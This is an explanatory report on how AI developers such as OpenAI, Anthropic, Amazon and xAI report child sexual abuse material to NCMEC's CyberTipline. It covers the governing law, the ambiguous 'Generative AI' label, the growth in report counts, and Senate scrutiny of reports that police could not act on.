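# How generative AI companies report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC

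## How an AI company becomes a CyberTipline reporter

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a private US nonprofit founded in 1984. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, the national system for reporting suspected sexual exploitation of children online. Parents, victims and bystanders can use it, but technology companies submitted 21.18 million of the 21.3 million reports it received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC calls these companies electronic service providers, or ESPs. For most of the system's history they were social networks, messaging apps and file hosts. Developers of chatbots and image generators have joined them since 2023.

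Most reports concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the term that courts and police now prefer to "child pornography". Federal statutes keep the older phrase and define it as a visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A written story or a chat is not CSAM under that definition, whatever it describes, because it is not visual.

Hash matching is one common way to find CSAM. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, a sort of fingerprint. The company compares the hash of each upload with a list of hashes of known CSAM and flags any match before anyone has looked at the file. NCMEC keeps such a list, and its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to take part. Hash matching finds only material that someone has already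 identified, so it misses images that a model has just generated.

### The duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code places the legal duty to report on a "provider", which is shorthand for an electronic communication service provider or a remote computing service provider. The section named both in full until U.S. Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) shortened the wording, and Tech Policy Press' *REPORT Act*, an entry in a tracker of technology bills, still describes the duty in those terms. Roughly, an electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, and a remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. Neither definition mentions AI. A chatbot or image generator that runs on the company's own servers and processes whatever the public types or uploads closely resembles a remote computing service. A laboratory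 that only publishes models for others to run is much harder to fit into either definition.

A company must report when it has "actual knowledge" of facts from which a violation of certain federal child-exploitation laws is apparent. The current text of the law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires the company, "as soon as reasonably possible," to send NCMEC its contact details, including a named point of contact, and to report the facts to the CyberTipline. A company that should have known but didn't has no such duty.

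Much of the rest is optional. If the facts indicate only that a CSAM offence may be planned or imminent, the company may report but need not. The section also lists useful information a company could include in a report (the user's email and IP address, the time of the upload, a location, the image itself, the complete communication), but leaves all of it to the provider's "sole discretion". A company can therefore comply fully by sending a report that detectives cannot use. NCMEC has complained about this to Congress more than once. Lauren Coffren (2025), testifying as head of NCMEC's Exploited Children Division in *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, told senators that the law does not oblige platforms to detect exploitation, to remove content after reporting it, or to send "timely, substantive, consistent information".

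Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or scan for material. This partly favours the industry, but there is also a constitutional reason for it. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but not private ones. Techdirt explained in April 2024 that if Congress ordered companies to scan, courts could treat them as government agents and throw out what they found. Defendants already make a version of this argument under the present law. Adam Blocker did so in a 2026 case summarised in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026). He argued that Dropbox's search of his files became a government search because Dropbox cooperated with NCMEC, which earlier decisions had treated as a government entity, but the court was sceptical.

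A company must report only material of which it has "actual knowledge", and it has no duty to search for any. This gives companies an incentive not to look, because searching can create reporting duties they would not otherwise have.

Congress last changed the section substantially in May 2024, with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology (REPORT) Act*. The Act added child sex trafficking and online enticement (persuading or coercing a child into sexual activity) to the crimes that providers must report. It also extended how long providers must preserve what they report, from 90 days to one year, and raised the maximum fines for those that "knowingly and willfully" fail to report. The maximum for a first failure rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly active users and $600,000 for smaller ones. For later failures, it rose from $300,000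 to $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

Making trafficking reports mandatory greatly increased their number. In *Lost and Exploited* (2026), her Senate testimony, NCMEC vice president Staca Shehan said that online platforms submitted 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. For a chatbot company, the enticement clause is probably more important than the trafficking clause, because enticement can consist entirely of words. A conversation in which a user works out how to approach an actual child can now fall under the reporting duty even if it contains no images.

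### From registration to the police

Companies register with NCMEC so they can file reports as an ESP, a step that NCMEC set up and Section 2258A does not require. More than 2,000 companies have registered, and about 23% of them are foreign firms that did so voluntarily. Just over 300 companies filed any reports in 2025, and five of those accounted for more than three quarters of the total. Registration alone is therefore a weak credential. A registered company that files nothing may have no abuse material on its service or may not have looked for it, and the totals don't show which.

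Suppose a user of an online image generator uploads a photograph to have it altered, and the company's software matches it to a hash on NCMEC's list. Someone at the company may check the match. The company then files a report with NCMEC, either by hand on a web form or automatically through an API that connects its systems to NCMEC's. The form has a "Generative AI" checkbox, though companies differ in what they mean by ticking it. The company chooses how much information about the user to include. The law treats the submitted report as a request to preserve its contents for a year, along with other reasonably accessible data that might give context.

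At NCMEC, software first checks whether analysts have already labelled the file. Often they have, since only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Unfamiliar files go to analysts, who label the type of content and the child's apparent age, and note details such as violence or the presence of an infant, so that police can decide what to open first. Companies can mark reports as urgent, and NCMEC identifies others through internal alerts and manual review. Together, these produced more than 53,000 urgent escalations in 2025.

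The next step is to establish where the offence happened, which determines who has jurisdiction. NCMEC classifies reports as "referrals" or "informational". A referral has enough information for police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location for the child or the offender. An informational report has too little, or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. Police can see both. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. Together, these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received that year by about two million. NCMEC does not explain the gap, so the two counts can't reliably be expressed as percentages of the total.

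If a report points to a US state, NCMEC sends it to police there, often to an Internet Crimes Against Children task force. If it points to the United States but to no particular state, NCMEC sends it to federal agencies. Most reports go to other countries, since 77% concerned users abroad, while 9% were US-based and 14% were of unknown origin. NCMEC has partner forces in 170 countries and territories, which can receive and rank their reports through an online case management tool.

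### What guidance companies get

The REPORT Act allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines within 180 days, and NCMEC did so. But Congress limited the guidelines to the signs of child sex trafficking and enticement, which excluded CSAM and anything specific to generative AI. The API documentation, which is written for engineers, explains how to file a report.

NCMEC also gives companies feedback, notifying those whose reports consistently lack substance. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports did not contain enough information to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC also deals directly with companies such as the dating app Grindr, which now engages regularly with it and has committed to attend the 2026 CyberTipline Roundtable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The committee credits the change to pressure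 from its chairman, Chuck Grassley.

That credit is significant because NCMEC has very little leverage. The Attorney General enforces section 2258A, and submitting a report with little detail breaks no law. The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants* recounts an allegation that when NCMEC raised a persistent fault in TikTok's reports, the company replied that it was busy with other priorities and could not commit to a date for fixing it.

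There is no public sign that any of this guidance is written for AI developers. NCMEC's 2025 report describes its services to companies at some length but mentions no guide for AI developers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who interviewed staff at AI companies, other platforms and NCMEC with her colleagues, found that the checkbox's meaning varied with the company that ticked it, which would be unlikely if every company followed a clear written definition. NCMEC may well give AI companies tailored advice in private or in the technical documentation, but there seems to be no published document that tells a new developer which prompts, outputs and training files to report, and how.

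### Four hard cases

Congress built section 2258A around people passing images to one another through a company's service. Generative AI produces situations that fit this picture badly.

When a user types a request for CSAM and gets a refusal, no image exists, and the listed CSAM offences all concern visual depictions. This case fits best under the optional clause, which lets the company report the prompt because it suggests that an offence may be planned. Reporting might be mandatory, since several of the listed offences also cover attempts and a determined request might count as one, but it is far from obvious that asking a machine for a picture of a nonexistent child is an attempt at any of them. The company must report if the text gives it actual knowledge of a listed crime, as it may when a user mentions a collection of real abuse images or a real child whom he is grooming.

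The duty to report is less clear for wholly synthetic images. Federal prosecutors can use section 1466A, which covers obscene depictions of minors even if the minor does not exist, but that section is not among the offences that trigger a report. The predecessor law, in OpenJurist's *42 USC 13032*, expressly included it. An obviously drawn or cartoonish image therefore seems to fall outside the mandatory duty today. A photorealistic one probably falls inside, because the federal definition of child pornography also includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor. Moderators can seldom be sure that no real child is involved, so reporting is the safer course.

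In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled on such images in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children, and with sending such material to a minor. They alleged that he made the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and conceded that no actual child appeared in them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court affirmed, relying on two Supreme Court precedents. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected substantially the same arguments for banning virtual CSAM that the government made in *Anderegg*. A third precedent, *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), lets governments punish possession at home of material that depicts actual children. The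 judges were uneasy about the result, given what image models can now do, but wrote of the lines drawn in those cases that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves". Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) notes a concurrence calling for further guidance from the Supreme Court.

The ruling changes little for a company deciding whether to report. Section 1466A was already off the reporting list. The ruling also concerns possession in a private home, left the other charges in place, and binds federal courts in only three states (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin).

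Known CSAM in training data raises a different problem, because there may be no user. A developer collects billions of files from the web, checks them against a hash list and finds matches. The section applies when the provider knows of facts that make a violation apparent, and it doesn't require the suspect to be a customer. A confirmed match to a known abuse image seems to meet that test, since somebody produced the file and somebody put it online. An unconfirmed match is less certain, particularly if the company has set its software to catch loose resemblances. Amazon filed more than a million reports of this kind in 2025 and labeled the material "potential" CSAM. A developer that trains on the same files without scanning them has nothing to report. Grassley (2026) asked NCMEC in March whether companies were "thoroughly investigating and reporting" abuse material that their models had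 used or created.

The last case is an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download and run at home. The reporting duty doesn't apply to the developer here, because it operates no service in the transaction and sees neither the prompt nor the picture. *Anderegg* is again the example. According to the government, Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and added components that enabled it to depict genitals. The CyberTipline report came from Meta in October 2023, after an Instagram user sent images to a minor's account and explained in the messages how he had made them. If he had kept the images to himself, no company would have had anything to report. Meta noted in its report that one image looked computer-generated. Police traced the account to Anderegg and searched his home.

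### Which AI companies have stayed out

NCMEC approaches companies that have not registered, according to a June 18, 2026 letter to its president, Michelle DeLaune, from Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who helped to write the REPORT Act. Ossoff (2026) asked which companies remained unregistered and were not reporting "even after NCMEC conducted outreach and provided the reporting protocol", and which of those had AI products that turned up in other companies' reports. A company in the latter group would need to explain why it files no reports when, for example, social networks keep reporting material made with its image generator.

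Ossoff set a deadline of July 22. Afterwards, at an online press conference with Ossoff, John Shehan of NCMEC said that the Georgia Bureau of Investigation had received 14 reports involving AI-generated CSAM in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first quarter of 2026. Neither the Office of Sen. Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, which published the counts, nor 95.5 WSB's *AI-generated child sex abuse reports surge in Georgia* (2026), an Atlanta radio station's August story on the increase, named an unregistered company. As of early December 2026, no answer to the question about unregistered companies appears to be public.

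## What AI developers report and what a "generative AI" report means

AI companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their reports to NCMEC. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publish half-yearly counts. Google gives company-wide figures, and Meta does not appear to publish an AI-specific figure. The counts are easy to misread because much of what AI companies report is older CSAM that a user uploaded or that software found in training data, with no AI-generated image involved.

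### Where the companies look

Uploads get the most attention. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes hash matching against material identified by OpenAI staff or by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit that builds detection software. OpenAI also runs a Thorn classifier, a machine-learning model that flags likely but uncatalogued CSAM. In a letter to Senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI says it also checks image uploads against hashes from Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people trying to remove explicit images of themselves as minors. OpenAI exempts some customers from that check if they meet strict requirements.

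Anthropic relied on hash matching alone for longer. In May 2025, it said it was still exploring tools for finding unknown CSAM (Anthropic, *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments*, 2025). By January 2026, it listed classifiers alongside hash matching (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching can also catch some AI-generated images, because NCMEC offers companies a list of hashes for them, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

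Policies on prompts differ more. OpenAI says it reports all instances of CSAM, "including uploads and requests". A request that produces no image usually falls under the law's optional clause, so this policy goes further than the law clearly requires. NCMEC would like companies to do this, and its policy page *Briefly* lists reporting exploitative prompts among the preventive measures AI services can take. OpenAI's policy is narrower for fiction. It bans the accounts of users who try to get the model to write sexual stories about minors and reports them "when apparent CSAM is involved", so a written story alone seems to lead to a ban without a report.

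Anthropic runs classifiers on both prompts and Claude's answers. Its published breakdown has a category for grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor, but none for requests for CSAM. Claude did not generate images or video as of May 2025, so it could not produce CSAM as federal law defines it. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* now states more narrowly that Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video. OpenAI's models generate images, but the company's counts don't separate uploads, requests and outputs.

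OpenAI also says it removes CSAM from its training data and reports any it confirms. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working with outside partners to set up hash matching and reporting for its training data. It had begun running a general filter for sexual content on images collected from the web.

It is harder to find out whether a person looks at the material before a company reports it. OpenAI's trained reviewers see content only after a classifier has flagged it, but the company does not promise that they check every report. Anthropic's transparency page doesn't address this. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) states that automated tools found 99.57% of the content Google reported in the second half of 2025, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone then viewed the content. NCMEC asks companies through its reporting system whether they viewed each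 file they send, so it may know the answer even though the public does not.

Many people use these models through other companies' products, which complicates the counts further because one incident could appear in the model maker's count, the app developer's count, both or neither. Anthropic applies hash matching on its own services and leaves partners that host Claude to do their own screening. It monitors use of its API, through which other companies build Claude into their products, but tells those companies that they are responsible for safeguards on their own services. OpenAI notifies a developer whose users try to upload or generate CSAM, and bans the developer if the problem persists. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* asks developers to tie every upload to a user and to send an identifier with their requests, which helps OpenAI detect abuse.

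Google's and Meta's reports come largely from services that have nothing to do with running an AI model. When Meta reported Steven Anderegg, it was reporting Instagram messages, and the images came from another company's model. Any count from Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, can cover only the services it runs itself, not the copies of its models on other people's computers. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* quotes a general statement from Stability AI that it has introduced safeguards, and Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists it among the new members of that industry child-safety alliance, but neither the statement nor the membership shows how much Stability AI reports.

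### Why the counts have grown

OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. A company spokesperson gave WIRED three reasons for the increase (*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, 2025). OpenAI had expanded its capacity to review and act on reports in late 2024, more of its products had begun accepting image uploads, and it had more users. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled in a year, but that growth alone would have raised the number of reports only to about 3,800.

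Some of the increase came from putting fewer pieces of content in each report. The 947 reports in early 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three per report. A year later, the 75,027 reports covered 74,559 pieces, about one each. The amount of content therefore rose about 23-fold, while the number of reports rose about 80-fold. A 23-fold increase is still far more than user growth would explain. OpenAI's other two reasons probably account for much of the rest, though nobody outside the company can work out how much.

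OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for January to June 2026, the newest figures available there. The number of reports rose 69% from the same months of 2025. These figures don't show how many offenders there were, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, and it also counts supplemental reports, which give NCMEC further details on the worst cases.

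Anthropic's numbers are smaller but have risen quickly too. It reported 859 images between mid-April 2024 and the end of March 2025, and then 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025 alone. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) gives 15,079 reports. The change of unit from content to reports makes the last comparison inexact. Anthropic does, however, say what prompted the reports. Hash matches led to 12,614 of them, the classifier for unknown CSAM to 2,018, and grooming, trafficking and similar concerns to 193. (These add up to 14,825. Anthropic does not explain the other 254.)

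So at least five-sixths of Anthropic's reports concerned files that closely matched material already on a hash list. Most of the reports probably describe a person uploading a known abuse image, which is the same conduct a file host would report.

OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in early 2026, but this is poor evidence that its products are more dangerous. OpenAI's models generate images, and its count includes requests. A developer that searches more thoroughly for abuse material will also report more, so a low count could reflect either less abuse or less detection.

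### What the "Generative AI" label means

NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI in January 2023, and in October it added an option for companies to flag a file as AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes the API documentation's definition of the label: "The file contains content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence."

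Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software library generated from NCMEC's reporting format, shows the "generative AI" label as a yes-or-no field attached to a file, alongside others such as whether the file depicts an infant or is spreading virally. A company must also choose one of eight incident types for each report, none of which mentions AI. It has to put anything more specific in a free-text box.

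Under the written definition, a photograph of real abuse found in training data should not get the "generative AI" label, because no AI made it. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues found in a Stanford interview study published in May 2025 that companies don't keep to that definition. A ticked "generative AI" box could mean a new AI-generated image, a text prompt asking for one, an attempt to upload known CSAM as part of a prompt, or known CSAM in a training set. Without a note from the company, these reports look the same.

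Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which drew on interviews with 52 people, including platform staff, police, legislators, educators and victims, found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they find without systematically trying to determine whether it is AI-generated. That leaves NCMEC and the police to work it out. A report can therefore contain an AI-generated image even if the box is empty, just as it can lack one when the box is ticked.

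In July 2025, the New York Times reported that companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images. Engadget described Amazon's reports as instances of AI-generated CSAM. In January 2026, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated CSAM, because they all came from scans of training data. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated CSAM.

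*Position* (2026), a July paper calling for new approaches to AI safety, repeats the error after it was corrected. It states that NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025. It compares this with 7,000 in "2023-2024", although NCMEC's own count for those two years is about 71,700.

Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single box with more specific options. A contact there replied that NCMEC was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul meant to allow "more granular and clearer reporting", but that reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to give. That's true, but it's a weak defence of the present form. An option for material found in training data would have taken a company one click to select and could have prevented the largest misunderstanding of the year.

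### How NCMEC divides the 2025 reports

NCMEC counts reports with a generative AI "nexus", meaning that the technology played some part in the exploitation, which is broader than "AI-generated". NCMEC published the first breakdown for 2025 in *The Work Never Stops* on March 31, 2026, and its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* showed the same figures in May. By August, NCMEC had changed the total and the remainder on that page.

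| What the reports concerned | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reports with no actionable information | 1.1 million | Not mentioned |
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Attempts to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Use of AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, no text prompt included | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
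| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| AI nexus, but role of AI unclear | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million | More than 400,000 |

The new total clearly leaves out Amazon's reports. NCMEC does not explain why the remainder is larger, but the increase appears to correct a shortfall in the May figures. Without Amazon, those figures should have come to about 400,000, but the rows add up to only 330,000. Raising the remainder to 200,000 closes the gap. It also means that NCMEC can't tell what role AI played in about half of the reports it still counts.

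The change also affects the trend. NCMEC's page gives 67,000 reports for 2024, so reports rose more than 22-fold in 2025 by the old total and about sixfold by the new one. The sixfold figure may not compare like with like, because the 2024 count may include Amazon. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If those are part of the 67,000, leaving Amazon out of both years would make the increase about elevenfold.

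NCMEC also says in its annual report that "more than 182,000" reports involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM. It gets this number by adding three of the categories: 7,000 for generating or possessing, 30,000 for attempts with a file and a prompt, and 145,000 for engaging with or altering a CSAM file. The last category makes up about 80% of the sum and is the hardest to interpret. "Alter" suggests that a user made a new abusive image from an old one. "Engage" could include much less, such as uploading an abuse image for a chatbot to describe, which OpenAI says some users do. It is also unclear whether "without text prompts included" means that the user typed nothing or that the company left out the prompt when it reported the file.

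All of this may be serious criminal conduct, and a person who uploads CSAM to a chatbot possesses CSAM whether or not the chatbot responds. But only the 7,000 reports in the smallest of the three categories clearly contain AI-generated images, though some of the others probably do too. Google's August announcement incorrectly describes all 182,000 reports as "involving AI-generated content".

### The labelling gap

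Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorized more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labeled just over 11,000 that way. NCMEC blames the companies for the discrepancy and says the label is critical to how police triage and investigate reports. Investigators who know that an image is probably synthetic can first pursue images that may show a child in danger now.

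The comparison is imperfect because companies had no option to flag files for the first nine months of the period, although there were few AI reports then. NCMEC's figure may also include files sent in by the public, which no company had a chance to label. But public reports are a tiny share of the total, and neither problem plausibly explains a ratio of 14 to one. A better explanation, from the Stanford interviews, is that most platforms weren't trying to determine whether material was AI-generated.

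OpenAI alone reported more than 74,000 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, so given the 11,000 figure, it can't have labelled most of them as AI-generated. The New York Times still listed OpenAI's reports among the AI-related ones. NCMEC must therefore use more than the file label to decide which reports have a nexus, perhaps including which company sent the report, though it hasn't published its rule.

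Google's reports may soon change these numbers. Brooks, who heads the company's work on products for children and families, announced in August 2026 that classifiers now tag likely AI-generated files in its reports to NCMEC, whichever company's model made them. In 30 days, the system tagged about 50,000 files, or roughly 6% of those it analyzed. That is more than four times as many AI labels as the whole industry had applied in three years. About 11% of Google's 53,000 reports in that period contained at least one tagged file.

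It is also almost a third of what NCMEC's own staff had labelled over those three years, which is harder to explain. The amount of AI-generated material may have grown very quickly in 2026, NCMEC may have missed much of it earlier, or Google's classifier may be tagging too much. The classifier also tags images only partly made with AI, and Google says that a tag is context for investigators rather than a final determination. Whatever the explanation, the number of industry labels is likely to rise sharply in 2026, and some of the increase will come from better labelling.

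The Georgia figures that John Shehan of NCMEC presented are narrower than the national ones because they cover only reports that involve AI-generated CSAM, including the output of "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Georgia had 14 such reports in 2023 and 448 in the first quarter of 2026. The Office of Sen. Ossoff called this a 3,100% increase, but that figure compares a whole year with a single quarter, so it understates how much the pace of reports rose. At the first-quarter rate, Georgia would receive nearly 1,800 reports in 2026, about nine times as many as in 2025.

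This series avoids the main problem with the nexus count, because it should not include training-data matches or chats without images. But it depends on companies giving enough detail to place an offence in Georgia, and NCMEC says that reports from several companies, including xAI, improved markedly in early 2026. Some of the 448 may therefore be cases that would not have reached any state police force a year earlier.

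## What makes a report useful to police: Amazon, xAI and the Senate inquiry

An actionable report contains enough information about a suspect, a victim or a place for police to start investigating. Police need a location first, and they usually look for it using the IP address from which someone uploaded a file or typed a prompt. An IP address can be too imprecise, because many customers of one phone network may share it. Meta (2026) told a Senate inquiry that since January 2025 it has also sent the port number, which helps police identify one device behind a shared connection.

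Police also need grounds to ask a judge for permission to demand account records. Meta's software judged some users to be children although they had given adult ages. Officers told Meta that its reports didn't explain this judgment well enough for a court to grant that permission. Meta now adds the user's profile text and at least 30 messages of conversation. For an image generator, the closest equivalent is the prompt, since it can show what the user was trying to make.

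When abuse material comes from training data, the developer has no user to identify. The most useful detail in the report is then the web address the file came from, because NCMEC can ask the host to remove it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 of these notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average.

### NCMEC's test for poor reporters

NCMEC calls a company a "poor reporter" if it files more than 100 reports in a year and at least half of them contain no location for a suspect or child. It gave the Senate a list of nine such companies for 2025, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC's annual report uses nearly the same test and names twelve. Four AI reporters appear on at least one of the two lists.

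| Reporter | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's finding | Senate list | Public list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | 0% had actionable location information | Yes | Yes |
| Invoke AI | 2,838 | 0% had actionable location information | Yes | Yes |
| X.AI | 135,000+ | More than 90% not actionable at first | No | Yes |
| Character Technologies | Not given | More than half lacked adequate location information | No | Yes |

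Amazon reports material from its AI work through an account called Amazon AI Services. Invoke makes image-generation software, Character Technologies runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and X.AI (usually written xAI) develops the chatbot Grok. Amazon and Invoke had signed the voluntary Safety by Design principles. NCMEC doesn't explain why xAI is on only one list. A likely reason is that xAI had already resubmitted its old reports with locations, and that the public list is based on the original reports.

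The test is narrow because a company can pass it by supplying a location, even if the rest of the report is of little use. Snapchat and Meta are on neither list. Yet police rated as inactionable more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback. They also closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of information, according to The Washington Times (2026).

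Still, missing locations are a large part of the problem, and Amazon accounted for many of them. In 2025, NCMEC couldn't determine a location for more than 10% of industry reports, or at least 2.1 million. Amazon's 1.1 million would be roughly half of that minimum.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon opened the AI Services account in 2024 to report what its software found while scanning data for AI projects. The software compared images and videos from the public web with hashes of known CSAM, and Amazon set it to accept loose matches. Before training its models, Amazon removed whatever the software flagged, and it sent NCMEC a report for each item. Amazon sent an average of 84 reports a day through the account in 2024 and about 3,000 a day in 2025.

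NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not include the file, its hash, or any information about where or how Amazon had found the match. An analyst could learn little more from them than that Amazon's software had flagged something.

This helps explain why the New York Times's July 2025 misreading of the reports lasted so long. A couple of months later, NCMEC published a blog post about the "alarming increase" without explaining what the reports contained. Pfefferkorn found the same misreading in a press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models.

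In January 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation of Amazon's reports, which The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon said that about 99.97% of its reports came from scans of "non-proprietary training data". Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called Amazon "an outlier" and said of its reports, "There's nothing then that can be done". According to NCMEC, the other companies that scanned training data had made only "a handful of reports" in total, but these gave more detail about the source than Amazon's did.

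That comparison now looks less reliable, because NCMEC's March breakdown lists 12,000 training-data reports excluding Amazon's, which is more than a handful. McNulty also said that, Amazon aside, the AI-related reports of 2025 had come in "really, really small volumes" and contained details that NCMEC could pass to police. If she meant all AI-related reports, this is hard to reconcile with what NCMEC told the Senate seven weeks later about xAI, which had filed more than 135,000. She may have meant only training-data reports. Pfefferkorn took the remark to cover AI-related reports in general, and concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume".

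Bloomberg's correction soon proved wrong too. In January, the reports seemed to show that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of images of real abuse. Amazon (2026) told the Senate in April that human reviewers had since checked the files and confirmed 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports for 2025 as CSAM, or about one in 250. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives, files that its software had flagged wrongly.

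#### Who should have explained the reports

Pfefferkorn had sent NCMEC her criticism on the day Bloomberg's story appeared. Part of it concerned the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" box. She pointed out that NCMEC had known for at least a year how differently companies used the box, and that a company filing hundreds of thousands of automated reports was unlikely to write a clarifying note in each. The form also had no dedicated field to identify the hash match behind a report.

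She criticized Amazon most harshly in an update the next day, writing that it shouldn't "knowingly flood" NCMEC with reports that were useless at best. A few sentences from the company at the outset would have prevented the confusion. She drafted them herself, explaining that the reports came from training data, the threshold for a match was deliberately loose, many matches were probably wrong, and none of the material was known to be AI-generated.

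NCMEC replied that Amazon had chosen not to give details, and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the previous week. But in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that the new account would not produce actionable reports, because the scanned data came from third parties. It had kept the account separate so that these reports would not dilute its other reports.

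Both versions could be true. Amazon doesn't claim to have warned NCMEC in 2024 about the loose threshold. But if it did explain that the account was for scanned third-party data, NCMEC had a good clue to what the reports were long before the New York Times story. Pfefferkorn asked whether anyone at NCMEC had called Amazon when the numbers jumped. McNulty said her team had been "really clear" with Amazon that the reports were inactionable, so the two organisations were evidently talking. Neither organisation told the public what the reports were until reporters asked.

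Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which complicates the relationship. Amazon says its support in 2025 paid for improvements to how the CyberTipline processes reports. That same year, Amazon sent the CyberTipline a million bad reports. NCMEC criticised Amazon by name, in the press and to the Senate, so the funding didn't keep it silent. Outsiders can't tell whether the funding made NCMEC slower to speak.

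#### Amazon's defence

Amazon defended the loose threshold as a precaution. "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning," a spokesperson told Bloomberg, acknowledging that this produced many false positives. This reasoning is sound for cleaning training data. Amazon scanned billions of items, so mistakenly discarding a million innocent ones removed less than one file in a thousand, while a missed abuse image could be used to train a model.

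The argument is much weaker for reporting, where every false alarm takes up NCMEC's time and possibly a detective's. Amazon could have deleted every loose match and reported only those that a person had confirmed. The law gave it some reason to report more, since a company can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much. But it is doubtful that an unchecked loose match gives a company the "actual knowledge" that triggers the duty to report.

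Amazon also told Bloomberg in its defence that, "because of how this data is sourced," it lacked the information police need to act on a report. But NCMEC told the Senate that an Amazon representative had said the company's systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or user. Later events support NCMEC's account. By April, Amazon had found web addresses for confirmed files, where available, and given them to NCMEC. By August, its new reports included source addresses, file names and the files themselves, and people were checking matches from the public web before Amazon reported them.

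Scraped data rarely identifies who first posted an image, so Amazon was probably right that these reports could never resemble those from a chatbot with registered users. But the company could have supplied the addresses much earlier. Some of the 4,376 confirmed files may have stayed online for a year or more while the reports about them sat among a million false ones.

### xAI's resubmitted reports

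xAI's reports, unlike Amazon's, concerned people who used its products, and xAI had information about them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC found more than 90% of the reports inactionable at first because they said too little about the user. NCMEC staff met xAI's staff at the company's headquarters in 2025. In the end, NCMEC took the problem to X Corp., the affiliated company behind the social network X. After X Corp. stepped in, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller details, including locations.

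Fernández (2026), a government-affairs head at xAI, described a smoother process in his letter to the committee. NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked "certain details", and xAI "promptly arranged" a meeting. By January 10, 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users. It also rebuilt its reporting software to add names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, along with IP addresses and session data.

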